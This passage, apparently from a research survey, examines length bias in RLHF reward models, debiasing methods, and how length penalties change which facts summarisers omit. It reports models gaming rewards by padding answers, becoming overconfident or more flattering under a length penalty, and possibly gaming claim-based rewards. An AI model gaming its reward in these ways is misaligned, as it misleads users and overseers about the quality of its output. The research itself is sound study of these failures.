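| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after standard training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |
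| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |

The share for Stack may be high because the starting model's answers were already near the maximum length, so it could gain little reward by writing more. WebGPT and Stack also had few outputs of similar length before and after training, which makes the comparison within bins less certain. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the shares were 15%, 57% and 19%.

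A reward for length alone did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The last two rows are evidence that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight outputs was longer than the length-trained model's output but did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, because repetitive filler would have taken the model too far from its starting point and it had to reach its target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the KL penalty, the length-only models wrote longer answers on those two datasets but won less often (53% and 51%).

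Pressure to write longer summaries may therefore increase coverage even when the reward does not measure facts. The shares in the table also cannot be read as shares of padding, because a longer answer that improves by adding another useful point counts as a gain from length.

Still, some of the growth was padding. In one of the paper's examples, the question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After training, its answer was about six times as long, covered safety concerns and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice.

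### Where the preference for length comes from

As with the Reddit summaries, the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the preferred choice 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models amplified this imbalance. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to the same prompt, the correlations between length and reward were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

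The researchers tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. It was confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer was the preferred one, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The model learned length easily and relied on it where it had learned no better way to tell the answers apart.

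Whether a reward model favours longer answers depends on what people are judging. One reward model for harmlessness gave scores that had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a short refusal is often harmless. Training a model to score well on it did not make answers longer.

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth in length by changing either the reinforcement learning or the reward model's data. Each entry below gives the average number of tokens and the win rate against standard training. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

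| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Triple the KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Add a length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72, 44% |
| Skip outputs above a set length | 127, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Rescale rewards by their recent average and spread | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Balance the preference data by length | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
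| Add pairs with an answer to the wrong question | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Train only on pairs with low confidence | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the answers from 230 to 128 tokens and barely affected the judges' preferences, so much of the removed text was probably padding. On RLCD, most of the changes that shortened replies also made the judges prefer them less often. Either the cuts removed useful content or the judges preferred length for its own sake, and we can't tell which from these figures. Singhal and colleagues warn that AI judges may also have a length bias.

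The best result came from balancing the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The trained model then wrote shorter answers than before training, and judges still preferred them to those from standard training. On RLCD, balancing still left a correlation of 0.62 with length. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 62% to 53%, close to guessing, because the model had little besides length to base its predictions on. Later methods had to correct the preference for length without losing accuracy.

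### Recent reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove length bias from the training data and have sometimes overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a 2023 reward model built on the language model DeBERTa and four newer ones from the Skywork and AllenAI families. All but the DeBERTa model scored near the top of a standard benchmark.

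Their main test separates length from correctness. For each of many school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether it sees the original correct solution or the expanded one.

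The table gives these results along with three correlations between length and reward. The first two pool responses to many different prompts from the RewardBench2 benchmark. The third is calculated across 64 responses to the same prompt, then averaged over 512 general prompts.

| Reward model | Correct and concise wins | Correct and wordy wins | Pooled correlation, uncorrected | Pooled correlation, corrected | Same-prompt correlation, uncorrected |
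|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that solution was much longer. The newer reward models had the opposite bias and often scored a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was wordy.

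The uncorrected figure uses the reward model's original score. For the corrected figure, Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that distinguishes wordy mathematics solutions from concise ones, removed it, and calculated the score again. Neither figure adjusts for the quality of the responses, so neither measures how much of the correlation is unjustified.

The correction lowered DeBERTa's correlation but slightly raised the others, because the newer reward models penalised wordiness in mathematics and removing the direction removed some of that penalty. Only AllenAI-Llama-8B's increase was statistically clear. The paper's confidence interval for Skywork-Llama-8B's corrected figure does not contain the figure itself, so one of the two must be a misprint.

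The pooled correlations also exaggerate the effect on training. If essay prompts get long responses with high scores and simple questions get short ones with lower scores, the pooled correlation will be positive even if length makes no difference among responses to the same prompt. Training and best-of-N selection both compare outputs for the same prompt, so the same-prompt correlation is more relevant. It lies between −0.06 and 0.17 for these reward models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and different models to write the responses, so the size of the fall is only approximate.

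None of these tests involved summaries. A wordy solution to a mathematics problem can be three times as long without containing anything new, but a longer summary usually includes more of its source. A reward model that has learned to score long answers lower could therefore penalise a summary for covering more. In the hospital example, a length penalty of 0.022 per token removes only the courtesies. If the reward model already subtracts 0.01 per token for length, the total penalty is 0.032 and the summary also loses the anticoagulant line.

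## Training experiments: penalising or removing the preference for length

Developers who want shorter outputs can remove the preference for length from the reward model or subtract a length penalty during training. When Singhal and colleagues tried versions of both in 2023, none worked on every dataset. Newer methods do better, but researchers have tested them on chat, question answering and general benchmarks, none of which measures lost content. It is therefore still unknown whether a corrected reward model gives a higher score to the summary that includes a fact its reader needs.

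### Taking length out of the reward model

The ODIN method (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two output layers, or heads. Training pushes the length head's score to correlate with length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it, while the two together must predict which answer people chose. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested ODIN on the WebGPT data. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.51 to −0.07, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 62% to 58%.

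A cheaper approach corrects the scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, collect many outputs with their rewards, fit a smooth curve of average reward against length, and subtract it. If *b̂*(*L*) is the height of the curve at length *L*, the corrected gap between two outputs is

$$\hat\Delta = \big(r_\theta(x_1) - r_\theta(x_2)\big) - \big(\hat b(L_1) - \hat b(L_2)\big)$$

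The curve comes from locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives nearby points more weight. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A plain penalty of 0.001 per character left it at 0.21, partly because it made some reward models favour short outputs. Combining the curve with the penalty raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.1 points. When Huang and colleagues used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points.

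The method assumes that longer outputs are, on average, no better than shorter ones, so it can remove credit for extra content, as a length-controlled win rate can. Suppose 30-token summaries of hospital stays earn an average reward of 1.0 and 45-token summaries earn 1.6. A 45-token summary that includes the anticoagulant instruction scores 1.8, and a 30-token summary that omits it scores 1.3. The longer summary leads by 0.5, but the method attributes the 0.6 difference between the averages to length, so the shorter summary leads by 0.1 after the correction. This happens even if the longer summaries scored higher on average because they covered more.

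Correcting length bias also depends on how reward changes with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. It then retrains the reward model to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions, alternating between the two models every eight training steps. In the paper's dialogue data, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell, a pattern that a fixed penalty per token cannot match. With the corrected reward model, the answers selected from sets of eight averaged 125 tokens instead of 148, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 68% to 73%.

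These corrections have a drawback that appears when researchers separate the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer from those in which they preferred the shorter one. The table combines figures from Zhao and colleagues with a comparison from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). Each entry is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred answer higher.

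| Reward model and study | Correction | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues | None | 81% | 57% |
| | Length penalty | 80% | 59% |
| | ODIN | 79% | 60% |
| | Learned curve | 74% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B, Zhao and colleagues | None | 81% | 48% |
| | Length penalty | 79% | 52% |
| | ODIN | 77% | 57% |
| | Learned curve | 69% | 66% |
| FsfairX, Shinoda and colleagues | None | 95% | 78% |
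| | Length penalty | 93% | 85% |
| | Fitted curve | 93% | 86% |
| | Neuron edits | 95% | 78% |

Every correction in the table except the neuron edits improved accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer and reduced it where they preferred the longer one. Zhao and colleagues argue that their method has not made the reward model less capable, because a model that always picked the longer answer would get every pair in the "longer answer preferred" column right without reading either answer. Better results after training support this argument. But if one summary in a pair leaves out a needed fact, the better summary will usually be longer, so lower accuracy in that column could also mean that the reward model has become worse at penalising omissions. Zhao and colleagues note that people tend to rate thorough answers higher in tasks like summarisation, and that the right correlation between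 reward and length may not be zero.

On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the trade-off was much larger. When Shinoda and colleagues applied the fitted curve to FsfairX, accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on pairs where the more elaborately formatted answer was correct, and rose from 50% to 80% on pairs where the plain answer was correct. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the change.

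Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks length or one of four other style features, such as bold text, and fixes each one at its median value. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. For FsfairX, the method avoided the loss on longer answers but gained almost nothing on shorter ones, so it may have changed the model too little to do harm.

#### Separating length from content

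A reward model could learn the difference between length and content if its training data varied one and held the other constant. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had a language model write such data. They began with 50,000 pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, A, to the shorter one, B, and created two kinds of variant:

- Same content, different length. The language model rewrites A at the length of B, for example by cutting filler and repetition. If the reward model originally scored A higher but scores B above the rewritten A, length probably drove its choice. The new training pair then teaches it to score B higher.
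- Same length, worse content. The language model removes details from A or alters its facts while keeping the length about the same. The new pair teaches the reward model to score the original A higher.

By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. After retraining on about 412,000 new pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy on a general benchmark only rose from 49% to 51%. Both final figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the reward model had lost its preference for length without becoming much better at recognising quality. Even so, a policy trained with it produced outputs 45% shorter than those of a policy trained with the original reward model, and its length-controlled win rate was 37% instead of 19%.

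The pairs with degraded content come closest to training a reward model to detect omissions, because the version with missing details gains nothing from being shorter. However, Kim and colleagues report no separate measure of whether the policy's answers kept those details. The method also depends on shortening a text without losing content. That is easy with a padded chat answer but much harder with a summary, where nearly every phrase may carry a separate claim. If the rewritten A has lost a needed detail, the reward model may be right to score it below B, and the test would then wrongly count the lower score as length bias.

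The right length also depends on the request. Bu and colleagues contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", which calls for a full answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which doesn't. Their method, ALBM, keeps both of ODIN's heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + g(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

The weight *g*(*x*) sets how much length should count for that prompt. Bu and colleagues divided their test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups, based on the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. On the length-sensitive pairs, the ordinary reward model chose wrongly 19% of the time, ODIN 45% and ALBM 30%. On the length-neutral pairs, the error rates were 64%, 39% and 47%, respectively. ALBM's overall accuracy was 63%, slightly better than the ordinary reward model's.

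Answers averaged 261 tokens from the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answer to the ordinary policy's 37% of the time, preferred the ordinary policy's 28% of the time, and called the rest ties. ODIN's policy lost slightly more often than it won. A summariser trained this way might learn to write a longer summary for a complicated hospital stay than for a forum post. But *g* depends only on the prompt, so it gives the same credit for ten extra tokens whether they name an allergy or repeat the diagnosis, and the quality head has to distinguish the two.

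### When correcting one bias feeds another

A length penalty can do damage that measuring length would not reveal. The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter chat model, subtracting λ/100 per token from its reward. There were four training runs at each λ setting of 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of responses | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
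| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that a correct answer carries a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would be chance. Responses became 17% shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident while its accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 points. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, which suggests that the model kept most of its knowledge but became worse at putting it into answers. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes.

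The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" because they add words. Reward models then tend to treat the remaining text as confident. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one undeserved source of reward shifts training towards another that correlates with it.

The experiment used general chat prompts, not summaries, so it gives no estimate of how often a summariser would behave this way. The mechanism could still apply to summaries. Shortening "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" saves a word, and a reward model might well score the result no lower. The summary would then present an uncertain diagnosis as certain, which a count of missing topics would not detect.

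Agreement with the user is another possible substitute. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other readers judged that they were. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery, although measured flattery did not change by a statistically significant amount in the GRPO experiment.

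#### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated from such a set can certify the correction, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in it.

The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test answers. Only the model from which training starts differs. Since the test set is identical, so is every score calculated on it. After training, however, the four policies end up in different places:

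- True quality rises and no other bias changes.
- True quality rises, but another bias changes too.
- True quality does not rise, and another bias changes.
- True quality falls, although no other bias changes.

This could happen if a correction removed the reward for length but left a small reward for sounding certain. A model that rarely hedges would improve, because it has little to cut except padding, while a model that often hedges would cut its hedges and become overconfident. The test set contains neither model's new answers, so the correction gets the same score in both cases.

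The proof shows that these cases can exist, not that they are common. A companion theorem shows that developers can tell the four outcomes apart by training one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then comparing their outputs for true quality and every other bias of concern. In practice, however, developers have to estimate true quality, and the comparison can only rule out biases that they measure. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models. Their list does not include coverage, so a summariser could pass all of these checks and still omit more facts than before. Its developers would also need to measure claim recall.

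The researchers then surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. None of the published studies reported enough evidence to certify success. True quality fell for five of the methods in at least one setting, either in the original results or in the researchers' own retests. For another 12, the studies measured an improvement in the trained policy but did not track a stated list of other biases. For the remaining 13, the studies did not measure the change in the policy's true quality.

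One retest used the fitted curve of Huang and colleagues, and the pooled correlation was again misleading. Over all the prompts in one benchmark, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the stronger reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original preference for or against length. On school mathematics problems, the same method left all five reward models favouring longer answers. Using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. With one reward model, mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

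### Summarisers trained with a length term

Two recent summarisers had an explicit length penalty in their reward, and neither used human preferences. In both cases, the results depended heavily on what the rest of the reward measured.

*SUMONE* rewards its summariser when a frozen model can use the summary to reconstruct hidden parts of an AI agent's history. Researchers split the old part of the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hid half of them. An AI judge gave each reconstructed block a recall score *r*<sub>i</sub> and a precision score *p*<sub>i</sub>. The reward was

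$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where Ω is the set of hidden blocks, |*S*| is the summary's length and *L*<sub>max</sub> is the largest summary allowed. The researchers found that λ = 0.1 worked best. At that setting a summary that uses its entire budget loses only 0.1, out of a quality score that can reach 2, so the price per token is low.

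The trained model has 2 billion parameters. Its summaries were about a tenth as long as the history they replaced on a web-search benchmark, and just under a third as long on a software-engineering benchmark. The agent using these summaries scored 0.48 on web search and solved 59% of the software problems, compared with 0.52 and 63% when it kept its full history. Its running costs were about three-quarters lower on both benchmarks than with the full history. When the agent wrote its own summaries, it scored 0.44 on web search and solved 56% of the software problems.

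The results are less favourable on LongMemEval-S, a direct test of memory that asks questions about long chat histories. The summaries were about a ninth of the original length. The table compares keeping the full history with using summaries from three versions of the same small model: one with no extra training, one trained on an AI judge's opinion of the summary as a whole, and one trained on reconstruction. The two trained versions had the same data and length penalty.

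| Type of question | Full history | No extra training | Judge's overall opinion | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from one session | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Facts from several sessions | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Dates and order of events | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Facts that changed | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

An agent can often finish a task without a detail that the summary left out, or look it up again, but a question about that detail can't be answered without it. This probably explains why the summaries lowered scores by four points on the agent tasks and by 30 points here. Another possible reason is that the training data came from web search and software engineering, not chat histories.

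Rewarding reconstruction worked better overall than rewarding a judge's general opinion. Training on the judge's opinion made memory worse than no extra training. But rewarding reconstruction did not improve results on questions about time, even though the prompt told the summariser to preserve exact dates. The reward may be too coarse to preserve them. A date takes up only a few tokens in a block of 512, so omitting it barely changes the share of the block that the judge counts as recovered. Omitting "until 14 March" from the summary of a long clinical note would have a similarly small effect.

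Doubling the length penalty λ to 0.2 lowered the web-search score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the memory score from 0.47 to 0.38. A developer who measured only web search would have missed the drop in memory, which was three times as large.

The researchers describe reconstruction as a stand-in for mutual information, which here means how much the summary reveals about the hidden blocks beyond what the visible history already shows. Content that the reconstructing model could have guessed adds little to the reward, so the reward usefully favours surprising facts over routine ones. But surprising facts aren't always important. The random identifier in an error message is as hard to guess as a patient's drug dose, and a reward based on information doesn't distinguish between them.

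#### Summaries for a ranking model

The job-search summariser mentioned earlier had a narrower purpose. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained it for LinkedIn, where a small ranking model reads a search query and a job description and gives the probability that they match. Descriptions had a median length of about 900 tokens and made up 94% of what the ranking model had to read. The summariser's reward was

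$$R = -\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{sum}} \,\|\, p_{\text{raw}}\big) - w\left(\frac{L_{\text{sum}}}{L_{\text{raw}}}\right)^2$$

The first term measures how much the ranking model's answer changes when it is given the summary instead of the full description. The second is a length penalty. It squares the ratio of the two lengths, so an extra token adds less to the penalty when the summary is shorter. At half the original length, an extra token adds about seven times as much as at 7% of the original length.

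| Method | Reduction in length | Loss of ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for a summary | 52% | 2.5% |
| Training without a length penalty | 66% | 1.0% |
| Training with *w* = 0.4 | 93% | 2.0% |
| Training with *w* = 1 | 95% | 2.2% |
| Training with *w* = 10 | 98% | 3.9% |
| No description at all | 100% | 9% |

The trained summaries at *w* = 0.4 were about a seventh as long as the prompted ones and still lost less ranking quality, so length alone is a poor measure of how much useful content a summary keeps. The rows differ in optimiser as well as penalty, so small differences between them are hard to interpret. Quality usually fell sharply once the reduction in length passed 93% to 95%. Behdin and colleagues believe that the summariser could no longer shorten the wording at that point and had to drop information.

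They also tried a penalty that applied only to summaries longer than a third of the original length. With a large weight, it still produced summaries that were 92% to 94% shorter. They attribute this to the size of the penalty for exceeding the threshold, which led the policy to stay far below it. A threshold therefore protects facts less reliably than its value suggests, because a summariser that cannot control its length exactly will leave a margin below it.

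The reward does not measure whether a summary is useful to a job-seeker. If the ranking model ignores a requirement to work nights, the summariser can drop it without being penalised, even if applicants would want to know about it. Even a condition that does affect the ranking can disappear if few training queries mention it, because the 2% limit is an average over queries and can hide a large loss on rare ones. These omissions are not a fault while only the ranking model uses the summaries, but they would be if the company showed the same summaries to users.

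LinkedIn's tests with real users compared the finished system with one that had no ranking model of this kind, because the version that read full descriptions was too slow to launch widely. Users dismissed 7% fewer jobs with the finished system, but that result reflects the whole ranking system, so it doesn't show how much the summaries lost.

### Rewards that pay for content

A reward can also count the facts themselves. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes of conversations between doctors and patients. Before training, GPT-4o extracted a list of claims from each conversation. For each note the summariser wrote, the system then calculated claim recall against this list and claim precision, the share of the note's own claims that the conversation supported. The reward was ten times the F1 score,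 which combines the two:

$$R = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 800 conversations. On held-out conversations from the same dataset, recall rose from 65% to 69% and precision from 84% to 90%. On a second dataset not used in training, recall rose from 65% to 70% and precision from 89% to 91%. GPT-5, acting as an independent judge, found fewer omissions in the trained model's notes, particularly in the patient's own account and the treatment plan. This is the only experiment in this section that measured lost content directly.

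About 30% of the claims were still missing after training, although probably not all of these were omissions. The reward gives every claim equal weight, so it does not separate harmless gaps from serious ones. For example, if a conversation has 20 listed claims and a note covers 14 of them with 90% precision, the reward is 7.9. Covering one more claim at the same precision adds about 0.3, whether the claim concerns a penicillin allergy or the patient's journey to the clinic.

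Weighting every claim equally would cause more trouble if developers added a length penalty. A claim's reward per token would then depend only on how briefly the note could state it, so the model would first drop the claims that need the most words. A dose with conditions attached ("half a tablet unless the pulse is below 60") would be more at risk than a short remark about the weather. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that developers could give claims different weights. This would address the problem, but somebody would then have to judge how important each claim is.

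A model could game the reward by writing down everything, because an accurate note that repeated the whole conversation would have nearly perfect recall and precision, and the formula does not penalise length. The trained model does not seem to have done this, since GPT-5 picked its notes for brevity more often than the original model's. Leaving out a claim that GPT-4o failed to extract at the start does not lower recall, so the reward does not discourage that omission.

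Another option is to let an outcome decide which facts matter. Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *RASPER*, trained a summariser for hospital discharge notes. A second model reads the summaries together with the patient's coded diagnoses, procedures and medicines. Depending on the task, it predicts whether the patient will return to hospital or which medicines doctors will prescribe at the next visit. If *ℓ* is the error of that prediction, the summariser's reward is

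$$r = \bar\ell_5 - \ell$$

where *ℓ̄*<sub>5</sub> is the average of the five smallest errors for the same patient before the summariser's training began. A summary therefore earns a positive reward only if it leads to a better prediction than the patient's record had previously supported. The reward has no length term, but the prompt asks for a concise summary, and training includes a KL penalty. On two large collections of hospital records, the system predicted both outcomes better than the methods the researchers compared it with.

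Rewarding summaries for how well they predict an outcome addresses the problem of weighting all facts equally, because a fact counts for more if it changes the forecast. But the summariser can still omit facts that don't help predict the chosen outcome. For example, an allergy may have little effect on readmission because staff know about it and avoid the drug. The summariser could then leave out the allergy without losing reward, and the next doctor to read the summary might prescribe that drug.

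The medical codes create a further gap. The predicting model already has the patient's list of medicines, so repeating an anticoagulant in the summary adds little to its forecast. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues want the summary to complement the codes rather than duplicate them, but a person who reads the summary without the codes would not learn that the patient takes an anticoagulant.

The reward could also favour wording that signals the outcome without giving the evidence, because the predicting model keeps learning while the summariser trains and the two can adapt to each other. A phrase such as "high-risk patient" might improve the forecast as much as the three findings that justify it, in far fewer words. The KL penalty discourages strange wording, but it would not prevent a phrase this ordinary. Better predictions would not show whether the summaries kept the findings, but comparing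 them with the original notes claim by claim would.

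## Length-budget tests: which content goes first

A shorter summary has to leave out more of its source, but the training experiments don't show which facts a model gives up first. Researchers can find out by asking a model to summarise the same text at several lengths and recording what disappears as the limit tightens. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* reports a detailed test of this kind. It covers 13 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, and four kinds of text:

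| Kind of text | Documents | Average length in words | Questions | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of randomised clinical trials | 200 | 290 | 21 | 6.5 |
| Related-work sections of language-technology papers | 185 | 459 | 14 | 11.4 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 13 | 12.4 |
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 10 | 29.6 |

The researchers asked for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and measured which questions each summary could still answer:

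1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that they typically answer, such as which condition a trial treated. The researchers merged questions that asked for the same thing.
2. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into claims.
3. A third model checked which of those claims the summary supported.

A summary's score on a question is the share of the answer's claims that the summary supports. Suppose a trial compared a new diabetes drug with an older one and a placebo. If the answer has one claim for each treatment, a summary that omits only the placebo scores two-thirds.

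### From ten words to two hundred

Even 10-word summaries of the trial abstracts scored fairly well on the study's topic and the condition it treated. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A reader of a 50-word summary will therefore usually know what the trial was about, but often not how the researchers ran it or whether chance could explain the result.

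How often the abstracts mentioned a topic did not determine whether it stayed in the summaries. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects and 40% mentioned biological markers, but each topic kept a steady place in the summaries of the abstracts that mentioned it.

The summaries left out some content even when there was room for most of it. A 200-word summary of a 290-word abstract has a compression ratio of only about 1.5. GPT-4o's summaries at that length covered 81% of the claims on average, and Llama 3.1's covered 71%, although the two models wrote about the same number of words.

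Each model tended to leave out the same claims when it summarized the same trial abstract repeatedly. Across five summaries by the same model, agreement on which claims to include was about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with one another than with models from other families. Asking the same model to try again is therefore an unreliable way to recover a missing fact, and a different model may omit it too.

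GPT-4o wrote the list of questions from finished summaries, so the list could not cover a fact that all of those summaries omitted. The prompt also asked for questions answerable from most documents of the same kind, which made the list less likely to cover details that matter in only a few of them.

This design also varies only the length requested in the prompt, not the models' training. It can't show whether a length penalty in the training reward would remove the same content, because what a model cuts to meet a word limit depends on the priorities it already has. The penalty and the word limit might remove content in the same order, but *SUMONE*'s results suggest that what remains also depends on the rest of the reward.

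### Where models and physicians disagree

The researchers asked 18 specialists, including three physicians for the trial abstracts, and the models themselves to rate how important it was for a summary to answer each question. The table compares both sets of ratings with the models' behaviour, meaning how fully their summaries answered each question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5. The researchers chose these questions as examples, so the gaps may be larger than usual.

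| Question | Models' behaviour | Models' ratings | Specialists' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: main outcome | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: main treatment | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Trials: results compared between groups | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: significant statistical results | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: how researchers chose and divided participants | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Trials: implications and recommendations | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
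| Astrophysics: main findings | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Astrophysics: link to existing theories | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Astrophysics: limitations | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Astrophysics: broader context | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

All three physicians gave statistical results the highest rating, and one called them the main thing that physicians look for. The models' summaries covered these results only about as well as would be expected for content rated 2.5. But the summaries nearly always kept recommendations, which the physicians rated at 2. One physician wrote that drawing implications is the reader's job, which is harder when a summary keeps the recommendation and drops the statistics.

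Across all the texts, the models' choices had an average rank correlation of 0.24 with the specialists' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best model reached 0.35. A baseline that filled the same space at random scored 0.22, so on average the models matched the specialists' priorities only slightly better than random selection.

The ratings record what people think is important, which may differ from what those people would put in a summary, so the researchers caution against treating them as a gold standard. The specialists also disagreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.46 between two physicians and 0.16 between two astrophysicists. Because the astrophysicists agreed so weakly, we can infer little about the models from a low correlation with them. The physicians agreed more, but the models' average correlation with them was still only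 0.25.

In most of the rows above, the models' own ratings match the specialists' more closely than their summaries do. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the specialists', compared with 0.25 for its summaries. A model can therefore rate a result as important and still leave it out, so its stated priorities do not reliably predict what it will include. The researchers recommend telling the model which content matters, in the prompt or during training.

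### What "be concise" removes

Many users ask for brevity without specifying a length. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, had a small version of Llama 3 summarise about 19,000 video transcripts and varied the wording of the request. The summaries averaged 162 words with no length instruction, 127 when the request said "short", 133 for "concise", 136 for "brief" and 343 for "long".

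Setting a summary's length in sentences rather than words changes its style as well as its length. One-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, almost the same as summaries with a 50-word target, which had two or three sentences. In eight-sentence summaries, sentences averaged 22 words. The model puts more into each sentence when the number of sentences is limited, so the limit removes less content than it seems to. Retkowski and Waibel did not measure which facts the summaries lost, or whether readers found a 50-word sentence harder to follow.

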